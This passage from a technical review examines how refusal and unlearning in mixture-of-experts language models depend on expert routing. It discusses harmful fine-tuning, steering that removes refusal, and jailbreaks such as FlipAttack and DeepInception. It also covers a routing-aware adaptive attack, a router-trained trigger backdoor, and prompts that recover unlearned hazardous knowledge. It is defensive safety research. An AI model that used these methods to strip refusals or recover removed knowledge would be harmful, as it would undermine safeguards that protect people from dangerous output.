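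Kim and colleagues measured a small drift. In OLMoE, it is around 0.001 overall after harmful fine-tuning and up to about 0.0025 in the upper layers. For small changes, the divergence is roughly half the variance of the changes in score, so a drift of 0.001 would mean that scores typically move by about 0.045. In the example, A leads C by 0.6, so a shift of 0.045 would not let C overtake it. The gaps around the cut-off may be much smaller in a real layer with 64 experts, but of the experts that run, those near the cut-off have the least weight.

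But an average can hide a few large changes. If one routing decision in 56 changed as much as A's fall to 1.3 and the rest stayed the same, the average drift would also be 0.001. OLMoE makes 16 routing decisions for the last token of each request, one per layer, so that would mean one such change in every three or four requests. Counting how often each refusal-linked expert stays among the top eight would show whether the drift comes from a few large changes or many small ones.

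### Drift and harm rise together

Kim and colleagues tracked drift and harmfulness over about 450 training steps. The two rose together in all three smaller models, and the researchers describe them as strongly correlated. They saw the same pattern when the fine-tuning data was entirely harmless, which fits the earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusal.

This correlation is weak evidence of a cause, because almost everything that training changes keeps growing for a while, including the distance between the old and new weights and the model's score on the new task. Any two such quantities will correlate over a single run. The runs on harmless data help a little, because they show that drift doesn't depend on harmful examples, but they have the same problem.

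Routing in OLMoE drifted much more in the upper layers than in the lower ones. Kim and colleagues think this is because language models tend to separate harmful from harmless requests after their middle layers. The difference could also arise because LoRA changes attention a little in every layer. These changes add up, so the routers near the top receive the most altered hidden states, whatever the request is about. Kim and colleagues measured drift only for harmful requests. If harmless requests drift just as much in the upper layers, then fine-tuning is changing the routing in general, and refusal is one of the things affected.

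All three models were particularly likely to answer harmful requests about fraud and deception or about privacy. If refusal is spread over the experts that handle each topic, drift in the experts for a few topics would produce this kind of pattern. But the pattern is weak evidence for that explanation, because the harmful training examples may have included more material on those subjects.

### Penalising drift

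If routing drift causes the harm, preventing it should keep the model safe. Kim and colleagues' defence, also called SafeMoE, penalises drift on a set of 100 harmful requests during training. It needs only the requests and the routing weights that the safety-trained model gave them, not example refusals. Training alternates between the customer's data and steps that reduce the drift. In OLMoE, the drift and the harmfulness score both fell after the first set of drift-reducing steps, at around step 150.

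The table gives harmfulness scores on two sets of harmful requests, JailbreakBench and HEx-PHI.

| Model and weights trained | Test requests | Before fine-tuning | After | After, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, attention only | JailbreakBench | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| OLMoE, all weights | JailbreakBench | 0 | 58 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, attention only | JailbreakBench | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| OLMoE, attention only | HEx-PHI | 0.3 | 79.7 | 6.3 |
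| Qwen1.5-MoE, attention only | HEx-PHI | 8.7 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, attention only | HEx-PHI | 5.7 | 83.0 | 3.3 |

These effects are large, and they hold in models with very different layouts. *SafeMoE* reports that with the penalty, scores on the customer's task stayed within 1 percent of those from ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty added 17 seconds, or about 2 percent, to a run that took 809 seconds. Kim and colleagues also raised the share of harmful examples in OLMoE's training data in steps from 0 to 30 percent. Harmfulness climbed steeply under ordinary fine-tuning, but the penalty kept it down.

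DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts, which no routing change can skip, yet it lost about as much refusal as OLMoE. This result gives no evidence that DeepSeek's ordinary training put much of the model's refusal in the shared experts.

The penalty has a setting, τ, that makes it better targeted than the plain drift measure. Kim and colleagues report that smaller values of τ focus the penalty on the top-ranked experts and substantially reduce harmfulness. This is how a temperature behaves, a number that divides every score before softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, the lowest value of τ that they tried, the four-expert layer has a drift of 3.0 when A's score falls to 1.3 and 0.28 when it rises to 3.5. Drift is now larger for losing A than for strengthening it, as it should be, by a factor of about ten.

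### Does the penalty work through routing?

The penalty clearly works against this attack. It is much less clear that it works by keeping the refusing experts in use.

In the attention-only runs, training can't change the routers, so the only way to lower the penalty is to change attention until the hidden states produce the old scores again. The penalty therefore acts on the hidden state, although Kim and colleagues measure the result in the routing. OLMoE's hidden state has 2,048 numbers, but a router with 64 expert vectors can respond to at most 64 directions in that space. Matching the old scores fixes the hidden state along those directions and in principle leaves the rest free. But LoRA has few trainable parameters, and it has to match the scores for 100 requests in 16 layers at once. The easiest way to do that may be to undo much of what the model learned from the harmful examples,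 including changes that the router doesn't respond to. Refusal and routing would then both recover because the hidden state had recovered.

Results for other defences in the same study are a reason to take this seriously. SafeDelta, which adjusts the weight changes after fine-tuning, reduced OLMoE's harmfulness from 62 to 13 on the summarising task. SaLoRA, which starts LoRA from values chosen to protect safety, reduced it to 24. Yet Kim and colleagues found that all the rival defences they tested left substantial drift in the upper layers. If drift of that size were enough to cause most of the harm, SafeDelta shouldn't have been able to remove four fifths of the harm. The routing explanation could still hold if SafeDelta put the few experts that matter back in their places without lowering the overall drift much. The drift measure can't rule that out, for the reasons the four-expert layer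 illustrates.

Kim and colleagues also applied the penalty to only some layers at a time. Penalising the top four layers of OLMoE reduced harmfulness much more than penalising lower ones, and penalising the upper eight did about as well as penalising all sixteen. These results would be expected if routing drift in the upper layers causes the harm, but also if the hidden state matters more than the routing. Attention in every earlier layer helps shape the hidden state that a router in layer 15 receives, so a penalty there constrains all of those layers. A penalty on the first four layers leaves attention in the other twelve free to change in response to the harmful examples.

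Kim and colleagues rely most on the run that trained every weight. In that run, the harmful examples could have changed the refusing experts directly, yet a penalty applied only to routing still cut harmfulness from 58 to 2. They take this as confirmation that routing is central to safety in these models. I am more cautious, because the hidden state that reaches an upper router has already passed through the experts below it, so a penalty that keeps the upper layers' routing scores close to their old values also restrains the lower experts.

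After fine-tuning with the penalty, the experts most active on harmful requests were more active than they had been in the safety-trained model. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's harmfulness score on HEx-PHI also fell, from 5.7 before fine-tuning to 3.3 after it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give these experts larger weights instead of copying the old ones. The routing explanation predicts that these experts' activity and refusal would rise together, but both would also rise if the hidden state marked requests as harmful more strongly than before.

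Steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden state as it runs, can remove refusal without directly changing routing. Marbut and colleagues subtracted a refusal direction from the hidden state of gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE, and the models then complied with 65 to 95 percent of harmful requests, depending on the model and system prompt. This result alone does not rule out an indirect effect through routing, because a changed hidden state can also change which experts run.

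Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, closed off that possibility in the layers they edited. Because the router's scores are dot products with the hidden state, a change *d* leaves all of them alone if

$$e_i \cdot d = 0 \quad \text{for every expert } i$$

They took the vector that pushes a model towards harmful answers and removed every part that fails this condition. Because the change could still affect routing in later layers, they also reset the part of the hidden state that the routers respond to in selected later layers. Across six mixture-of-experts models, this produced harmful answers to 53.3 percent of harmful requests on average.

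In the four-expert layer, such a change would leave A and B still running with weights of 0.60 and 0.40, but A would receive an input that no longer led it to refuse. The drift would be 0. This shows that a model can lose its refusals with no drift in a layer, in which case a penalty on drift would have nothing to correct. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to remove refusals without causing drift. However, steering is a deliberate intervention and fine-tuning isn't, so harmful fine-tuning may not work the same way.

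### Putting the original routing back

A more direct test is to restore the original routing in a model whose refusals have already weakened and see whether the refusals return. Kim and colleagues include this test in their conference slides. At intervals during harmful fine-tuning, they gave the fine-tuned model the safety-trained model's routing weights and measured harmfulness again. Harmfulness was lower than with the fine-tuned model's own routing.

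This test is the best evidence that drift causes some of the harm, because it leaves every trained weight unchanged and replaces only the choice of experts and the share each one gets. The penalty, by contrast, changes what the model learns. The result also fits the suggestion in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that safety training can work by biasing the router while some experts stay uncorrected.

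The slides label the result "Harmfulness reduced!" without giving a figure, so we can't tell how much of the harm comes from the change in routing. If using the original routing cut harmfulness from 60 to 10, for example, routing changes would account for most of the lost refusals, and a developer could recover them by restoring the router's choices. If it cut harmfulness only from 60 to 45, most of the damage would come from what attention now feeds to the experts, and a developer who monitored only the routing would miss it.

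Even a large drop in harmfulness is not convincing without another check. Forcing a fine-tuned model to use routing weights that belong to a different hidden state could garble its answers, and a classifier that looks for unsafe content will not count a garbled answer as unsafe. The simplest check is to force the original routing on the customer's task as well. If the model still summarises conversations properly, the drop in harmfulness is probably a real return of refusal. Another useful control is to force the routing from a version fine-tuned on harmless data for the same number of steps. Any benefit seen with the original routing should shrink under this control.

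The reverse swap, which would run the safety-trained model with the fine-tuned model's routing and leave its attention and experts unchanged, would be just as informative. If the model starts to give harmful answers, routing drift alone is enough to break refusal. If it still refuses, drift must need the changed hidden states to break refusal. Kim and colleagues report only the swap in the other direction in their slides.

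There is some evidence that a change in routing alone can produce other kinds of behaviour. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) fine-tuned only OLMoE's routers on contaminated data, keeping the experts frozen. The model then produced a target behaviour when its input contained a trigger, while its accuracy on clean inputs held up. In Kim and colleagues' attention-only attack, by contrast, the routers stayed frozen and routing drifted as a side effect. That drift could have caused the harm, but it need not have.

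## Can routing alone decide whether a model refuses?

A model's safety can depend heavily on which experts run. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse disguised harmful requests. Afterwards, 99 to 100 percent of its answers to such requests were harmless. They then kept the trained weights but made the model process the same requests with the experts it had used before this training, and the figure fell to between 54 and 61 percent.

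Kim and colleagues' slides show a similar swap, in which a model weakened by harmful fine-tuning gets a safe model's routing. Liang and colleagues gave a safer model the routing of a less safe one and published the figures.

### Restoring the original routing

The experiment used three jailbreaks. FlipAttack scrambles the characters of a request, DeepInception hides it inside nested stories, and Persuasion rewrites it as a persuasive appeal. For each jailbreak, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original model used while reading the prompts, then forced the trained model to use the same experts while reading them. The trained model's own routing resumed when it began its answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judged harmless, so higher is safer.

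| Jailbreak | Original model | All weights trained | All weights trained, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Training all the weights raised harmlessness by 52, 90 and 76 points, and restoring the prompt's original routing then lowered it by 38, 46 and 45 points. So between half and three quarters of the improvement depended on the prompt's new routing. The rest came from changed weights or from the routing of the answer, which the test did not restore. The same test on Mixtral lowered harmlessness by about 40 points.

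As in Kim and colleagues' swap, the forced routing could garble some answers, and if the judge counted those as harmless, the fall would look smaller than it is. But the mismatch could also weaken refusals even if the training had not relied on rerouting, which would make the fall look larger. A control on harmless requests would help here too.

The training also changed routing only modestly. Afterward, the model sent disguised requests to the jailbreak-activated experts 15 to 18 percent less often. If a shift that small accounts for half of the safety gain, either a few routing decisions matter a great deal or the forced routing does some other damage.

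A bigger reservation is that full training badly damaged the model. Judging from Liang and colleagues' comparison figures, OLMoE refused essentially every question in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, after full training against DeepInception. It solved about 1 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, down from 62 percent. Full training against the other two jailbreaks did less damage, but the model still refused more than 70 percent of the harmless questions. The experiment shows that heavy safety training can work largely by rerouting, but no developer would release a model in this condition, so it is weaker evidence about the gentler training that released models receive.

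### Moving refusal into the experts

RASA is meant to prevent this shortcut by training the experts while their routing stays fixed. It starts from pairs of prompts, each made of a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. Training drops any pair that stops fitting this description. For each expert *e*, RASA computes how much more often it runs on the disguised versions:

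$$\Delta_e = P(e \text{ runs} \mid \text{disguised, answered}) - P(e \text{ runs} \mid \text{plain, refused})$$

In the four-expert layer, where the disguise replaces A with C, Δ is −1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so RASA selects C. It freezes the routers and all other experts and trains C to refuse the disguised request, using varied refusals from another language model so that C doesn't learn only one stock phrase. Then it freezes the experts and trains the routers until the average routing weights on disguised requests are close to those on plain ones, which moves disguised requests back towards A and B. The two steps alternate for three rounds. After that, the disguised request should reach an expert that refuses it whether the routers choose A or C.

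Liang and colleagues also tested each of RASA's two steps separately. Training only the selected experts left OLMoE's harmlessness within 12 points of full RASA on the jailbreak used in training. Training only the routers left harmlessness at 18 percent against FlipAttack and 8 percent against DeepInception, lower than the untrained model's 47 and 10 percent.

Training only the router to send disguised requests along the same route as plain ones restored no refusals. This counts against the claim in SAFEx (Lai et al.) that jailbreaks succeed mainly because they bypass the refusal-linked experts, since restoring the route should then have restored many refusals. The test is imperfect because the training matches routing weights averaged over a batch of prompts, so individual requests can still go to different experts. But the result suggests that in OLMoE the content of the hidden state matters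 at least as much as the route.

The last two columns of the table show that RASA loses 4 to 6 points of safety with the original routing restored. This is partly because RASA is designed to change the routing less than full training does. Its routing diverged from the original by 0.004 to 0.006, compared with 0.022 to 0.054 for full training, so restoring the original routing undid less. The result still shows that a model can keep refusing when its experts are chosen as they were before safety training.

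Liang and colleagues ran two further tests on OLMoE to check whether the selected experts are responsible. In the necessity test, they restored the selected experts' original weights, and harmlessness fell from 100 to 31 percent. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92 percent. In the sufficiency test, they copied the retrained experts into the original model, and harmlessness rose from 10 to 74 percent.

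The random control in the necessity test is weaker than it looks because RASA had retrained only the selected experts. Most randomly chosen experts still had their original weights, so resetting them did nothing. The comparison shows that the retrained weights matter, which is almost guaranteed, but not that these experts had a special role before retraining. After all, retraining random experts also stopped the jailbreak used in training.

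The sufficiency test is more informative than the necessity test because it used the original router weights. The starting figure of 10 percent suggests that both tests used DeepInception. If so, the retrained experts alone accounted for 64 points of the 90-point gain, and the retrained routers alone, which the necessity test left in place, accounted for about 21.

An attacker who knows how a model's safety works can also target its routing. Liang and colleagues built an attack that adds text to a harmful request, optimising the text both to get an answer and to avoid the experts that RASA retrained. It succeeded 85 percent of the time against the original OLMoE, 60 percent against the fully trained version and 12 percent against the RASA version. Full training had made the model refuse nearly all ordinary jailbreaks, so the 60 percent success rate supports the idea that much of its safety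 lay in the routing. The fully trained model's experts had not learned refusal thoroughly enough to keep refusing when the added text sent the request to other experts.

### Why the selected experts sit in the lowest layers

For each of the three jailbreaks, 86 to 96 percent of the experts RASA picks in OLMoE are in the lowest four of the model's 16 layers, and none are in the top ten. Kim and colleagues found that routing drift after fine-tuning was largest in the upper layers.

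These results are consistent because the two groups compared different things. Kim and colleagues put the same request through a model before and after fine-tuning, so small changes could build up from layer to layer. Liang and colleagues put two differently worded requests through one model, so the inputs differed from the start. They argue that the disturbance from disguising a request begins in the lowest layers, where routing depends most on the particular input.

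RASA's selection method exaggerates the pattern. For each small batch of prompts, it picks the 128 of the model's 1,024 experts with the largest Δ. When Liang and colleagues averaged Δ over all the batches before ranking, the top 128 were spread almost evenly, with 4 to 12 in every layer. RASA picks more experts from the lowest layers because their Δ varies more from batch to batch, not because they respond more strongly to jailbreaks on average.

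These swings also make RASA less selective than its description implies. Over a full training run, it retrained between 234 and 265 different experts, depending on the jailbreak. The lowest four layers of OLMoE contain 256 experts, and the reported shares mean that RASA retrained at least 200 of them, about four fifths. Changing that many early experts alters the hidden state that every later layer receives. RASA may work by marking disguised requests as harmful early on and letting the unchanged upper layers refuse them. That would explain why copying the experts into the original model restored most refusals. It would also mean that the location of the selected experts is weak evidence of where refusal happens.

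### A model whose experts are all unsafe

*Dialectics of Alignment* (June 2026) comes closest to testing routing on its own, because Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues designed their system so that its safety comes from the router. They started from Mistral-7B, a dense model that gave safe answers to only 17 percent of harmful questions. They added LoRA experts to the feed-forward part of each layer and trained each expert on harmful answers about one topic, such as cybercrime or economic crime. They then froze the experts and trained a router in each layer to pick two of them per token, using 800 safe and informative answers that GPT-4 had written to harmful questions. They named the system SafeMoE, but Kim and colleagues' unrelated defence has the same name, so this report calls it "the unsafe-expert system".

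Used individually without the router, the experts gave safe answers 2.8 percent of the time. With the router choosing among all 18 experts, the system gave safe answers 90.8 percent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Nothing else in the model had changed. The router outputs only weights for the experts, so it can't produce a refusal directly. It has to combine harmful experts in ways that lead to a harmless answer.

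To test how much this depends on the experts, the designers paired the same kind of router with different experts and trained it on the same 800 answers each time. The table covers the four kinds of harm in those answers. Informativeness is scored from 1 to 10.

| Frozen experts | Safe answers | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Four trained on harmful answers | 83.5% | 7.5 |
| Four with random weights | 80.5% | 1.1 |
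| Four trained on subjects such as medicine and finance | 15.7% | 2.0 |
| Four trained only to refuse | 99.5% | 5.2 |

With the same router training, safety ranged from 16 to almost 100 percent depending on the experts. A router can only choose among the outputs its experts supply, and with some sets of experts no choice it learned was safe. The random experts scored 1.1 on informativeness, which suggests that their answers had hardly any content. Such answers can't do much harm, so they can score as safe without being useful. The experts trained on harmful answers are stronger evidence that routing can make a model safe, because their combined answers were both safe and useful.

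The timing of the router's choice also matters. In one variant tested by Hashemzadeh and colleagues, the router picked one expert for each token and used it in every layer, and 84 percent of the answers were safe. In another, the router picked an expert once, from the last token of the question, and kept it for the whole answer, and the answers became unsafe. The researchers conclude that a single routing choice can be enough to make a safe model unsafe.

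Anyone with the weights could bypass the router or merge the harmful modules into the base model, so the designers have not released the experts. The system holds up better against people who can only send it questions. An automated jailbreak called PAIR succeeded on 1 percent of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but on 25 percent of a sample from the dataset that supplied the harmful answers.

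This system shows that routing alone can decide whether a model gives harmful answers, even when no expert is safe by itself. However, its router was trained only on safety examples, while the routers of released mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss and Qwen3 were trained mostly on ordinary text, together with their experts. The system also gives no estimate of how often safety depends on routing.

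Increasing the number of unsafe experts from 4 to 10 to 18 raised the safety figure from 86.5 to 90.1 to 90.8 percent, but each version's router was trained on safe answers with all its experts in place. These gains don't show that a developer can safely add an expert to this system without repeating that training, and nobody has published a test of this.

### Unlearning takes the same shortcut

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer systems, while keeping everything else. One common method adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried several unlearning methods on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and both models lost far more general ability than dense models did.

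To find out why, Zhuang and colleagues tracked which experts ran on the unwanted text. As training went on, fewer and fewer of them were experts that the original model had used for that text. The researchers call this fake unlearning. The training measure improves because the experts that hold the knowledge stop running and experts that never held it take their place. Training then damages these replacements, which had other uses, so general ability falls.

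One of their tests trained the routers and left every expert unchanged, so it bears directly on routing. The table gives Qwen1.5-MoE's scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge, and MMLU, a general exam. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on both.

| Weights trained | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 59.8% |
| Experts and routers | 29.5% | 33.9% |
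| Routers only | 25.3% | 29.8% |
| Experts only | 25.4% | 32.4% |

Training only the routers lowered the score on hazardous knowledge to chance without changing any of the experts. But the general score fell almost as far, so the new routing kept the model from using most of its knowledge, not just the hazardous part.

Freezing the routers didn't stop the shift, because the changed experts still altered what later routers received. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, measured this on text that the model was supposed to keep handling as before. For each input, they divided the number of experts chosen both before and after unlearning by the number chosen at either time:

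$$\text{stability} = \frac{|S_{\text{before}} \cap S_{\text{after}}|}{|S_{\text{before}} \cup S_{\text{after}}|}$$

Here *S* is the set of experts that run. A stability of 1 means the same experts were chosen. The lowest reported value was 0.21, which in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that runs eight experts per token, corresponds to keeping fewer than three of the original eight. With one unlearning method, stability was 0.43 (about five of the original eight) when the routers could change and 0.57 (about six) when they were frozen.

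Zhu and colleagues then tested unlearning the way Liang and colleagues had tested safety training. They took questions whose routing had shifted and forced the model to use the experts it had chosen before unlearning. Accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 26 to 37 percent, so some of the knowledge was still in the experts. After unlearning with Zhuang and colleagues' remedy, which trains one expert and adds a penalty if the router stops selecting it, the same intervention raised accuracy from 25 to 33 percent.

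GRIP, a method from Zhu and colleagues, blocks the shortcut more strictly. It lets an expert's router vector change only in ways that keep the expert's score the same on every retained input for which that expert ran. On other retained inputs the score may rise, but not enough to displace a chosen expert. In the four-expert layer, any rise in C's score would have to stay below 0.2, because B leads it by that much. After training with GRIP, forcing the old experts raised accuracy only from 24 to 27 percent. Blocking the shortcut evidently made more of the forgetting happen in the experts' weights.

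An attacker may not need access to the router to recover unlearned knowledge. Putting five worked examples before each question raised the ordinary unlearned model's accuracy from 26 to 38 percent, and rewriting the question as a poem raised it to 37. In a dense model, the same prompts raised accuracy from 25 to no more than 28 percent. Zhu and colleagues did not track the routing under these prompts. The similar gains from both prompts would make sense if unusual wording sends the question back to the bypassed experts, but this needs to be measured directly.

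As in full safety training, unlearning in OLMoE therefore reached its target partly by changing which experts run, and forcing the old choice brought back some of what training was supposed to remove. Routing explains less of the effect in unlearning, where 11 points came back, and it may not explain all the lost ability either. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, suggest that the experts that run most on the unwanted text may run rarely on the text to be kept, so the part of training that protects general ability hardly reaches them. The experts that hold the knowledge would then change too much, whereas in Zhuang and colleagues' account they change too little. Both could happen in one model, in different experts or at different stages of training.

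### From deliberate rerouting to ordinary training

The unlearning results are the best evidence that an ability can remain in experts that a model has stopped using. For a model that keeps learning, the worry is that the bypassed ability is refusal. But the training in these studies favored routing away from particular experts. Unlearning rewards a model for not using what it knows, and safety training rewards it for routing away from the experts that answer jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues explain that the router changes first because one small matrix controls every expert in a layer and because, they found, the training signal was stronger for the routers than for the experts.

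Training on a new language or programming task includes no such reward, so any movement of harmful requests away from the refusing experts would be a side effect, as may have happened in Kim and colleagues' runs on harmless data. We can't tell from the studies of deliberate rerouting how large this side effect is or whether it grows as the model learns more tasks.

Ordinary training does not protect the routing that refusals depend on. A model that depends on routing for half its safety should therefore lose more refusals during later training than a model with refusal trained into its experts. Researchers could test this by training Liang and colleagues' two existing versions of OLMoE on the same series of harmless tasks and measuring refusals after each one. They could then restore the routing from the end of safety training to see how many of the lost refusals come back.

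This problem may arise sooner in the unsafe-expert system than in other models. Hashemzadeh and colleagues found that the system performed somewhat worse on MMLU and GSM8K, and they suggest training the router on more varied data to make the system more useful. That would further train the only component that makes the system safe.

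## How do continual learning methods add or retrain experts, and what do they keep fixed?

Continual learning methods for mixture-of-experts models differ mainly in how they treat a model's existing experts. Some add new experts, and the router chooses from old and new experts to fill the same top-k places. Others keep running the old layer for every token and add the output of small new experts to its output. Still others retrain a few existing experts without adding any.

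Most designers measure forgetting, but on tasks such as trivia, translation or mathematics. Only one of seven methods published between 2023 and 2026 came with a test of refusal. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) measured the model's safety each time it gained an expert. The safety score rose every time, but the model was poor at refusing from the start, so it had little refusal behavior to lose.

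### New experts that compete with the old ones

Lifelong-MoE is an early example. In *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on English web pages and Wikipedia, then text in other languages, then online conversations. They added experts before each new body of text. The largest version grew from 16 experts per mixture-of-experts layer to 28 and then 32, while the router still chose two per token.

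Lifelong-MoE creates new experts by copying existing experts and their router vectors, because random starting values worked poorly. It then freezes the old experts and their router vectors, and trains the new experts and router vectors on the new text, along with the attention layers and the ordinary feed-forward layers that alternate with the mixture-of-experts layers. At inference, requests aren't labeled as old or new, and the router scores all the experts and runs the top two.

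Since the attention layers keep changing, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the new text. The second term, weighted by λ, grows as the expanded model's predictions move away from those of the model without its new experts. This penalty covers only the new text, so it would protect refusals only if that text included harmful requests.

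The table compares Lifelong-MoE with two dense models, one that kept training on some old text and one trained with a penalty on weight changes. Trivia performance depends mostly on the English text, and translation performance on the text in other languages.

| Method | Trivia, after English text | Trivia, after other languages | Trivia, after conversations | Translation, after other languages | Translation, after conversations |
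|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong-MoE | 33.7 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 22.6 | 19.2 |
| Dense, a quarter old text | 25.2 | 12.2 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Dense, penalty on weight changes | 25.2 | 17.0 | 13.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 |

Lifelong-MoE forgot the least, but it still lost 40 percent of its trivia score, even though every expert that had learned from the English text kept its old weights and router vector. The loss must come from the layers that kept training, from competition with the new experts, or from both, and these results don't show which.

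Results from a smaller version of the model also give reason to doubt that freezing experts protects what they know. Chen and colleagues grew it from 4 to 8 to 16 experts, then tested it on trivia. It scored 6.90 with nothing frozen, 6.39 with only the old experts frozen, 6.82 with only their router vectors frozen, and 6.98 with both frozen. These differences are small enough to be noise, and I see no sign that freezing had much effect.

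Kim (2025), in *Dynamic Mixture of Experts Against Severe Distribution Shifts*, presents Dynamic MoE, which adds experts at regular intervals. (This is Donghu Kim, not the Kim who led the work on the SafeMoE defence.) A new expert normally changes a layer's output as soon as the router selects it. Some designers prevent this through function preservation, which means choosing starting values that leave the output as it was. For simplicity, Dynamic MoE does "not consider function preservation".

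Kim wanted to keep a network able to learn and deliberately did not address forgetting. In one test, Kim trained an image classifier on ten portions of a dataset, adding experts before each portion. Earlier portions stayed in the training data, so the test couldn't show forgetting. In another test, an agent learned to play Craftax, a survival game with several distinct stages, and got a second expert halfway through a billion steps of training. It did better than agents that had their full capacity from the start.

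Kim then looked at which expert the agent used during one game. When the agent left the first stage and entered the dungeon, the routing weight in one layer promptly shifted from the old expert to the new one. This is the intended division of labour, and Kim found it only in the agent that had grown. In a language model, the same shift could route harmful requests away from the experts that produce refusals. Dynamic MoE has no language results, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

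### Small experts on top of a fixed layer

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-CMoE*, worked with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They kept LLaVA's feed-forward network in every layer and added small LoRA experts beside it:

$$h = W_0 u + \sum_{i \in T(u)} p_i\, B_i A_i u$$

*W*<sub>0</sub> is the original feed-forward network, and *A<sub>i</sub>* and *B<sub>i</sub>* are the LoRA matrices of expert *i*. The router chooses only among the LoRA experts, so no routing change can switch off the original network.

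To find which layers need more capacity for a new task, the method adds one trial expert to every layer, trains these on a tenth of the task's data, and counts how often the router picks them on held-out examples. A layer gets a permanent new expert only if its trial expert ran much more often than the layer's average expert. The reasoning is that the old experts are sufficient if the router keeps choosing them. This saved about a quarter of the parameters that adding an expert to every layer would have needed.

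The new experts then train together with a new router, which starts as a copy of the old one with random entries added for the new experts. Everything else stays frozen, including the earlier routers. The method stores each task's router along with a statistical description of that task's inputs. When a question arrives, the method compares it with every stored description and uses the router of the closest task.

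Zhao and colleagues trained the model on eight visual question-answering tasks in sequence. Its average accuracy fell from 62.8 percent, measured on each task right after training on it, to 59.2 percent, measured on all the tasks at the end. With ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 62.1 to 44.2 percent. Freezing mattered here, unlike in the small Lifelong-MoE. When the researchers unfroze the existing experts and added no new ones, the model forgot roughly as much as it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

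The difference is probably that this method freezes everything an old answer depends on. If it picks the right router, the model repeats its old computation exactly, so any loss must come from picking the wrong one. This is clearest on the last task, which the model can't have forgotten because no training followed it. Accuracy on that task still fell from 62.0 to 59.4 percent when the method had to identify the task by itself. The method identified the task correctly more than 80 percent of the time on five tasks but only 47 percent on one, whose questions closely resemble those of another task.

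Zhao and colleagues also deliberately ran the finished model with the wrong router. The model correctly classified 94.5 percent of ImageNet pictures with the right router, 29.7 percent with the router and experts of the last task, and 36.6 percent with those of a random task. It still contained every weight it had used to learn ImageNet. Among these methods, this is the most direct evidence that a model can retain an ability but fail to use it because the routing is wrong.

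Refusal isn't one of the stored tasks, so the method would send a harmful request to whichever task looked most similar. LLaVA's own layers would still run, but the chosen experts' output could outweigh theirs.

Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning*, also add small experts to frozen original weights, but in attention instead of the feed-forward part. The experts share one pool of weights, and each task has a mask that selects which of those weights it uses. The pool stays trainable, so learning a new task can alter weights that an older task relies on. In the version that did best, the layer has two experts and runs both, so neither can be left out.

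At inference, the method compares the input with a stored key for each task and uses the closest match. On a sequence of varied language tasks, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat reached an average accuracy of 52.8 percent with 0.5 points of forgetting using this method, compared with 40.3 percent and 8.6 points using plain LoRA. The reported benchmarks measure only accuracy and forgetting on these tasks, although Meta had trained the chat model to refuse harmful requests and a refusal test before and after the sequence would have been easy to add.

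### Retraining some of the existing experts

*Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT), which adapts a model with fewer resources by retraining only the experts that a task already uses. The DeepSeek researchers tested it on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

ESFT first runs the model on a small sample of the new task's data, 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens. It gives each expert a relevance score *R<sub>i</sub>*, which is either the expert's average routing weight or its share of the places that the router fills. In each layer it takes experts from the top of the ranking until their scores reach a threshold *p*:

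$$\sum_{i \in E_s} R_i \ge p$$

where *E<sub>s</sub>* is the selected set. With thresholds of 0.1 for routing weight and 0.2 for share of places, this usually came to 5 to 15 percent of the experts. Only these train. The routers, attention, the shared experts and all other experts stay frozen. Any token can still go to any expert, both during training and afterwards.

| Training method | Average score on new tasks | Average score on general abilities |
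|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| All weights | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LoRA | 44.9 | 59.1 |
| ESFT, by routing weight | 50.2 | 60.6 |
| ESFT, by share of places | 49.4 | 61.5 |

ESFT learned the new tasks almost as well as full training and forgot less. Retraining the shared experts as well lowered the general score from 61.5 to 60.7.

Choosing which experts to retrain mattered less than the method's name suggests. When Wang and colleagues retrained the same number of random experts instead, the average score on new tasks was only 2.8 to 4.4 points lower, so about three quarters or more of the gain remained.

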